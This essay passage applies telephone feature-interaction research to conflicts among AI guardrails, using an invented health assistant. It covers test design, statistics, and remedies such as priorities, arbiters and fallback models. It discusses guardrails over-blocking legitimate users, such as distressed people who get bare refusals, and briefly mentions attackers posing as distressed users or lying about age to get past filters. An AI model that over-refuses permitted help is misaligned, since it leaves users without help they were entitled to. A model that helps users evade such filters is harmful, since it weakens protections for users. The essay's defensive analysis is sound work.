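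A conflict between two guardrails can also depend on more than two of the conditions these studies count. Emma's case involves only the redactor and the output classifier, but it also requires a message that gives an age, a question about a medicine that is dangerous for children, and a model that doesn't ask how old the patient is. A company that tested every pair of guardrails only with questions about adults' sore knees would miss the problem, so it needs to vary the test conversations as well as the guardrail configurations.

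In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues examined the Linux kernel, the BusyBox set of Unix tools, the GCC compiler and the Apache web server. All four programs had interactions among more than two features, and one in Linux involved 34. The paper gives that interaction an order of 33, because it defines order as the smallest number of features that produce an interaction, minus one.

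The large groups mostly reflected internal structure, such as code that the compiler includes only when several options are on. Interactions that a user could notice, such as faults in GCC or changes in Apache's speed, rarely involved many features, which is encouraging for pairwise testing. But Apel and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they looked for a different kind of interaction in each program. They also warn that developers may already have fixed many conflicts in mature software.

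The closest evidence on language models is less reassuring, because some of the agent failures that Zhang and colleagues found occurred only when three updates were combined. Agent updates aren't guardrails, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that three-way effects are negligible. The company should run all 32 configurations if it can.

### How many conversations?

It probably can afford to, because the full factorial doesn't need more conversations than the half fraction. To see why, start with one pair, such as the redactor and the input filter. The additive measure of their interaction combines the false-block rates with both guardrails, with each one alone and with neither:

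p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

If each of the four rates comes from its own group of n prompts and all four are close to p, the variance of this estimate is

4p(1 − p) ÷ n

At p = 2%, a standard error of 0.2 percentage points requires n = 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.002² = 19,600 prompts in each group, or 78,400 in total. Even then, an interaction must be about 0.4 points, a fifth of the original rate, to be distinguished from chance.

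Ten separate experiments of this size would take 784,000 prompts. A factorial design takes 78,400, because it can use the same prompts for all ten pairs. Each of the 32 configurations gets its own 2,450 prompts. For any pair, eight configurations have both guardrails on, which gives 8 × 2,450 = 19,600 prompts for that setting, and the same is true of the other three settings. The half fraction has four configurations for each setting and needs 4,900 prompts in each, so the total is the same. It saves only setting up 16 configurations, which in software usually means changing a few lines in a file.

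Both designs give a pair's average effect over all settings of the other guardrails. The company plans to release only the configuration with every guardrail on, so it should still test that one most heavily.

Using the same prompts in every configuration can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Most harmless questions pass whichever guardrails are on, and a few always get blocked. If each configuration is tested on a separate group of prompts, one group may contain more of the difficult questions, which adds noise. Pairing prevents this because every configuration gets the same questions. The engineer calculates p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ for each prompt, with 1 for a block and 0 for a pass, and takes the average.

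If the result is 1 or −1 for about 1% of prompts and 0 for the rest, its variance is at most about 0.01. A standard error of 0.2 percentage points then requires 0.01 ÷ 0.002² = 2,500 prompts. Running each prompt in four configurations takes 10,000 runs instead of 78,400. The saving depends on the share of prompts with a nonzero result, so the company should first estimate that share in a small trial.

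Pairing also helps when the company compares the calculated result with the assembled stack. For example, the recorded verdicts might imply 40 false blocks among 2,000 acceptable questions, while the assembled stack produces 58. Suppose 24 questions are blocked only in the assembled stack and 6 only in the calculation. McNemar's test uses just these 30. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.14% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

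By the same test, Alotaibi and Ahmed's result is strong, even with only 100 harmless prompts. All 23 differences went in the same direction, and the chance of that would be about one in four million if both directions were equally likely.

### Noise, zeros and false alarms

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so repeated tests will show some differences even when no guardrail has changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model set to always choose the most likely next word, which should have made its answers repeatable, but 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. They attribute this to how the computer groups prompts into batches, which can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely.

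The model that graded the answers was also inconsistent. When it graded identical text twice, its verdict on whether the answer was harmful changed in 4.7% of cases. To limit this, Alotaibi and Ahmed had it judge each distinct response five times and applied the majority verdict wherever that response appeared.

The health company should therefore run the identical stack several times and count how many results change. Only differences beyond that level point to a conflict. Two runs may not be enough. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparisons, the first two runs supported a clear conclusion that no longer held when they added a third.

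A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one distressed user in 1,000 gets a bare refusal, the company needs to test about 3,000 conversations with distressed users and see the supportive answer in every one.

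The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw no successful attack in 300 attempts on one of their stacks, though they did not call the success rate zero. The attempts were three rounds of the same 100 harmful requests, so if the later rounds added no new information, the upper limit on that rate would be about 3% instead of 1%. The choice of prompts also matters a lot. They set one detector to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions, and it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A larger sample of general instructions would not have revealed this.

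Testing ten pairs creates the opposite problem of false alarms. If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, ten independent tests of pairs that don't interact have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of raising at least one. Repeating a test and reporting only the best result also makes false alarms more likely. Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled their three rounds into one test because picking the smallest of three p-values would have roughly tripled the rate of false alarms.

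The company can use a stricter limit of 0.5% for each of the ten pairs, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. It would then need about 70% more conversations to keep an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of a given size. It can use fewer conversations by keeping the 5% limit for a first round and retesting only the suspicious pairs on new conversations. A pair that doesn't interact would have to be flagged by chance in both rounds, so the probability of any false alarm among the ten falls to about 2.5%. Some real conflicts will be missed in one of the two rounds, so if a conflict between a pair could hurt someone, as with the redactor and the output classifier, the engineer should read the conversations that changed, whatever the test result.

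## What can be done about a conflict once it is known?

Suppose tests confirm that the health assistant's input filter blocks distressed users who should get a supportive answer. If the company owns the filter, its engineers can retrain it. Similarly, telephone engineers who found a conflict before release usually redesigned a feature, according to *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002). Other remedies leave the features alone and control what happens when they conflict. A company needs these most when it can't change one of the components, such as a cloud platform's filter.

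### Fixed priorities

The simplest remedy is a priority rule like the one Zave describes for busy lines. In *Run-Time Management of Feature Interactions*, Jia and Atlee (2003) rank every feature. If two features' rules conflict, the system carries out every action in the higher-ranked feature's rule and none in the other's. A telephone company can rank emergency features highest and let users rank the rest.

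The health company could add a distress check and rank it above the input filter. A message that triggers both would go to the model, which can write a supportive answer. The output classifier might still block that answer, so the company has to rank the distress check against the classifier too. An attacker could also pose as a distressed person to get a question about poisoning past the filter.

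Another remedy is to change the order in which the guardrails run, which changes the input each one receives. But as with call screening and call forwarding, either order can be wrong for some requests.

Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, object that resolving conflicts by priority sacrifices one feature's action to another's and often requires someone to rank the features in advance. Five guardrails are easy to rank, but a ranking does not help six-year-old Emma, whose age the redactor removed, because the redactor and the output classifier never give opposing instructions.

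### Feature managers

A feature manager is a program that watches events and decides which features may act on them. The international standard for the Intelligent Network, an architecture for adding features to telephone switches, includes a feature manager. Bredereke notes that the standard leaves the manager's method to the implementers. Some early proposals relied on tables of which pairs of features could be active together. A table for 100 features must cover 4,950 pairs, and the next feature adds another 100.

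Jia and Atlee's manager works without such a table. Features propose changes to a shared record of the call, and only the manager can make those changes. It waits until all the features have responded, then approves as many proposals as it can without a conflict, favouring higher-ranked features. It also allows some clashes between a new restriction and something already under way. For example, when Teen Line starts restricting calls at 16:00, it doesn't cut off a call that began earlier.

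The orchestration code in a guardrail stack already acts as a feature manager, since it receives the guardrails' verdicts and acts on them. If the code waits for both the input filter and the distress check, it can apply a rule for messages that trigger both. A stack that stops at the first block can't apply such a rule, because it never gets the second verdict.

### Trying the alternatives and rolling back

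Marples and Magill developed a manager that needs no advance information about the features. It assumes an interaction whenever more than one feature responds to the same event. Reiff-Marganiec describes the procedure, which would work as follows for a subscriber with call waiting and call forwarding when busy:

1. Each feature runs inside a "cocoon", a program that can copy the feature and return it to an earlier state.
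2. A second call arrives. The manager sends this event to every cocoon, and each cocoon copies its feature before passing the event on.
3. Call waiting responds with a waiting tone, and call forwarding responds by redirecting the call. Any other feature reports only that it has finished. The manager has two responses, so it has found an interaction.
4. The manager feeds the first response to copies of the features and follows the consequences until nobody responds any more. This gives one branch in a tree of possible outcomes.
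5. The manager rolls the features back and tries the other response.
6. A human operator chooses a branch, and the manager sends the corresponding messages to the telephones. It can apply the same choice if the interaction occurs again.

The method requires a way to restore a feature's earlier state, either from a copy or by replaying old messages. All messages also have to pass through one point, as they do in an office switch but not in the public network. The method doesn't cover cases where one feature hides an event from another. For example, call waiting can prevent a caller with automatic callback from getting a busy signal. An input filter causes the same kind of conflict when it keeps the requests it blocks out of the monitor's records.

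Reiff-Marganiec replaced the operator with rules. His program removes duplicate outcomes, keeps those that satisfy the most features, and uses priorities to choose among them. He also extended the method to calls with several points of control.

Orchestration code could try alternatives too, because a draft has no effect until someone reads it. When the input filter blocks a distressed user's message, the code could still have the model write an answer, run the output checks on it, and compare the result with the standard refusal. This requires an extra model run and makes the user wait. It also works only while the code can still discard the result, since the code can't take back streamed text the user has read or undo an agent's cancellation of a prescription.

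The test for an interaction would also need to change, because two guardrails can both respond to a request by blocking it, which is not a conflict. The test would also miss the conflict over the supportive answer, because the input filter blocks it and no other guardrail responds in favor of giving it to the user. The manager could detect that conflict only if the company added a component that requests the answer, such as the distress check.

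### Suppliers who kept their designs private

Run-time methods seemed important because telephone companies were losing access to one another's designs. In *Hybrid Solutions to the Feature Interaction Problem*, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) assume a market in which companies "cannot or will not exchange information" about their features. An engineer can't compare two specifications if a competitor has one of them, and may not know that the competitor's feature exists until a call involves it. Calder and colleagues therefore concluded in their review of the field that only run-time methods that needed no detailed knowledge of the features could handle interactions between those of different providers.

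Some researchers got the missing information by observing features. Tsang and Magill ran each feature alone in a closed environment, recorded a "signature" of its behaviour, and stored it in a database for the feature manager to use during live calls. They could treat an old, poorly documented switch as a single feature and profile it the same way. Reiff-Marganiec points out that isolating a feature isn't always practical and a profile can't include the features at the other end of a call.

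A company could profile a cloud platform's filter without seeing its design. Suppose the filter blocks 1% of test questions about medicines when the company's own guardrails are off, but 6% of such questions in live use. The redactor's placeholders might be triggering the filter, the platform might have updated it, or real users might ask different questions from the testers. An engineer would still have to find the cause, because the profile only reveals the change.

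Few run-time methods reached industry. Calder and colleagues found two apparent industrial implementations, the Touring Machine and Mitel's MediaPath. They speculated that there weren't more because engineers had so far been able to handle conflicts at design time, and because changing the network's architecture had been too expensive. Run-time methods also added processing to live calls. The ones that resolved conflicts best relied on advance information about the features, which competitors kept private.

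### Negotiation

Both implementations used negotiation. In MediaPath, a software agent represents each feature. The agents write to a shared "blackboard" and can change one another's entries until they reach a common goal. In Griffeth and Velthuijsen's method, which ran on the Touring Machine, agents exchanged proposals and counter-proposals through a negotiator that could suggest solutions from past cases. For example, agents for number display and number blocking might agree to show the caller's company but not her number. Features in telephone networks had few ways to communicate with each other, so negotiation often required a new architecture.

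Most guardrails return only a score or a verdict, but the language model can propose alternative answers. In the invented paracetamol example, the output classifier rejects a draft that states how much damages the liver, and the source check rejects a vaguer draft. If the orchestration code gives the model both reasons at once, the model may write an answer that states the leaflet's maximum daily dose and warns against exceeding it. The code must still limit the number of attempts, and it shouldn't show the reasons to the user, who might use them to get around the guardrails.

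Negotiation works only if an acceptable compromise exists. The hypothetical poison-information service wants full answers to toxicology questions, while the model's developer wants to redirect many of them, and no rewording will satisfy both.

### Limiting what each part can affect

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave designed Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) so that features could affect each other only in limited ways. Each feature consists of one or more boxes, and simple two-way connections carry voice and signals between boxes. A router adds boxes to a call's chain as needed. Engineers can write each box separately, knowing that it can affect the others only through those connections.

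DFC had more commercial success than the run-time detectors. Zave reports in *Distributed Feature Composition* that her team at AT&T used DFC to deliver eleven advanced features in two months for the first customer trial of CallVantage, an Internet telephone service that later had 100,000 customers. AT&T later used DFC for its internal teleconferencing, which carried millions of minutes each working day.

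Conflicts are still possible in DFC. Bredereke criticises it for not distinguishing between a user, the user's role and the telephone. He had needed that distinction to separate different kinds of blocking. Zave also found that chained features can interfere with each other when they signal through the audio channel.

The example stack is already a chain, but the redactor affects everything after it. Kästner and colleagues describe stronger isolation in other software. Android, for example, keeps apps out of each other's files and makes them communicate through channels that the operating system controls. The health company could similarly have the redactor remove names and birth dates but pass on an age range in a separate field. The model and the output classifier would then receive the child's age range along with the question about aspirin. This would remove the cause of the conflict,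 but it would reduce privacy somewhat, because an age range combined with a rare illness might identify someone.

### When any block wins

In many guardrail stacks, any single guardrail can stop a request or an answer. This rule doesn't require anyone to rank the guardrails or know how they work, and it applies unchanged to new ones.

Many of the telephone methods resolved conflicts bluntly, by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defended this on the grounds that "a single call is very cheap". Ending it might annoy the users, but searching for a better resolution could take a lot of processing time and still confuse them.

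A refused answer, like a failed call, often does little harm. Someone with a sore knee can reword the question or ask a pharmacist. But a parent whose child has just swallowed tablets needs an answer quickly, and a person who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets a bare refusal may not try again. If an agent cancels an appointment and a guardrail then stops it from booking another, the patient is left without an appointment. Telephone engineers gave emergency calls special protection because the failure of one could do serious harm.

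The cost of a false block can also be part of the decision. Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, given all the verdicts, and let C_miss and C_block be the costs of a miss and a false block. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

or equivalently when

p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the company should block any answer with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a miss is only three times as bad, as it might be for a distressed user, the threshold is 25%. When a miss could be catastrophic, the threshold is close to zero, and it makes sense to let any one guardrail block the answer, provided that each guardrail's block raises the estimated chance of harm above the threshold.

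An arbiter is a program that combines the guardrails' scores into one decision. Similarly, in one of the telephone negotiation methods, agents rated goals from 0 to 100 and adjusted the ratings during the call, and the event with the highest value was chosen. For guardrails, the hard part is estimating the probability of harm, p. A score of 0.82 from the input filter doesn't necessarily mean an 82% chance of harm, and the arbiter can't treat the scores as independent evidence if the guardrails tend to make the same mistakes.

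The company could train the arbiter on labelled conversations. Kästner and colleagues describe such learned rules and suggest that the caption program's ranker could learn to give less weight to sentences containing "person". An arbiter might likewise learn to give little weight to a high self-harm score when the distress check has also fired. But a trained arbiter is another component without a full specification, and updating any guardrail could make its training out of date.

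### A separate rule for each output

Kästner and colleagues recommend default rules suited to each system, so that engineers don't have to foresee every conflict. If components of a smart home request different temperatures, the system can take the average. If components of a self-driving car request different speeds, it can take the lowest, on the assumption that this is the safest. Blocking whenever any one guardrail would block is similar, because it always picks the most cautious verdict.

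The driving example comes from Bocovich and Atlee, whose actual rule for acceleration is more complex. It gives priority to the driver's actions, then to those of safety features, then to those of convenience features such as cruise control. It selects the lowest value only among actions in the same group, so a driver who presses the accelerator overrides the speed limiter.

Bocovich and Atlee wrote a different rule for each output that more than one feature acted on. Their scheme averages conflicting steering commands, and it makes a warning light blink if one feature turns it on while another turns it off. There were only six such outputs, so six rules were enough for 24 features. They chose the rules by their own judgement of what was suitable, and the study tested whether their programming language could express them, so it provides little evidence about road safety.

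The health company could write similar rules for what its guardrails affect. These are proposals:

| Output | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Text that the model receives | Remove names and birth dates but keep an age range |
| Reply to the user | Any block withholds the draft, but a distressed user gets a supportive message that staff wrote in advance |
| Monitor's records | Keep every attempt, including blocked ones, and restrict who can read them |
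| Reviewers' queue | Put the most urgent conversation first, whichever guardrail sent it |

The prewritten message doesn't have to pass the output classifier, so a distressed user can get it even when the classifier would have blocked the model's own answer. Bocovich and Atlee leave open what to do when outputs affect one another, as brake pressure affects acceleration. The health company would have the same problem, because what the model receives affects the reply.

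### Asking a person

When several Android apps can open a video, the system asks the user to choose. The health assistant could similarly ask whether the aspirin is for an adult or a child. Asking works well if the user wants a correct answer, but an attacker can lie.

A human reviewer can handle an ambiguous case better than a fixed rule can, though the user has to wait, possibly for a long time. Marples and Magill could reuse an operator's choice because the same features respond to the same event again. Messages from users rarely repeat word for word, so a reviewer's decision about one message doesn't automatically settle the next. The decision may be more useful as a training example for the filter.

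### What deployed systems do after a flag

Deployed systems often replace a blocked answer with a preset message or an error. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response that names the policy area, so an application can choose its reply based on that area. Anthropic also lets the developer try another model, either by resending the request or by naming a fallback model in advance so that the system retries automatically.

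Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can send a refused request to other models. Its documentation says that a tester can list up to three fallback models, which Inspect tries in order, but only if a safety classifier refused the request. If they all decline, the tester gets the last refusal.

Substituting a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the first model's capability. The weaker model gives an attacker less help and may still write a good supportive answer. The substitution would not help Emma's parent, because the weaker model would receive the same question with the age removed.

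Developers also have to recognise a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text, but a June 2026 guide from Anthropic says that it carries the same "refusal" code as a classifier block. A careful developer would test for both. In Anthropic's managed agents, a refusal ends the turn and leaves the session idle, so an agent may leave a task half finished.

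Anthropic also advises developers to reset the conversation automatically after a refusal. This prevents the loop in which the refused text triggers the classifier again. In the invented example of the health assistant, though, a reset could delete the user's statement that she takes warfarin, and her next question about ibuprofen would then look like anyone else's.

### A retry that cost customers twice

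AI providers charge less for long conversations through prompt caching, which stores the processed beginning so the model needn't process it again. Suppose a customer has paid to cache a long conversation on Claude Fable 5 and a classifier then refuses the next request. Retrying on Opus 4.8 gets the customer an answer, but it has to cache the conversation too, and AWS explains that customers would normally pay for caching again.

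Caching and fallback each worked as intended, but they conflicted in a way that resembles the telephone benchmark's clashes between customer features and billing. The remedy was a "fallback credit", a one-time token that comes with the refusal and that the customer redeems on the retry. The customer has to switch on this option in both requests and send the retry to a permitted model. A developer who writes the retry code therefore has to keep track of another signal.

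Jia and Atlee warn that adding a feature can make two previously compatible features conflict, and a remedy is often a new feature. If the health company adds a distress check, it will have six guardrails instead of five, and 15 pairs to screen instead of ten.
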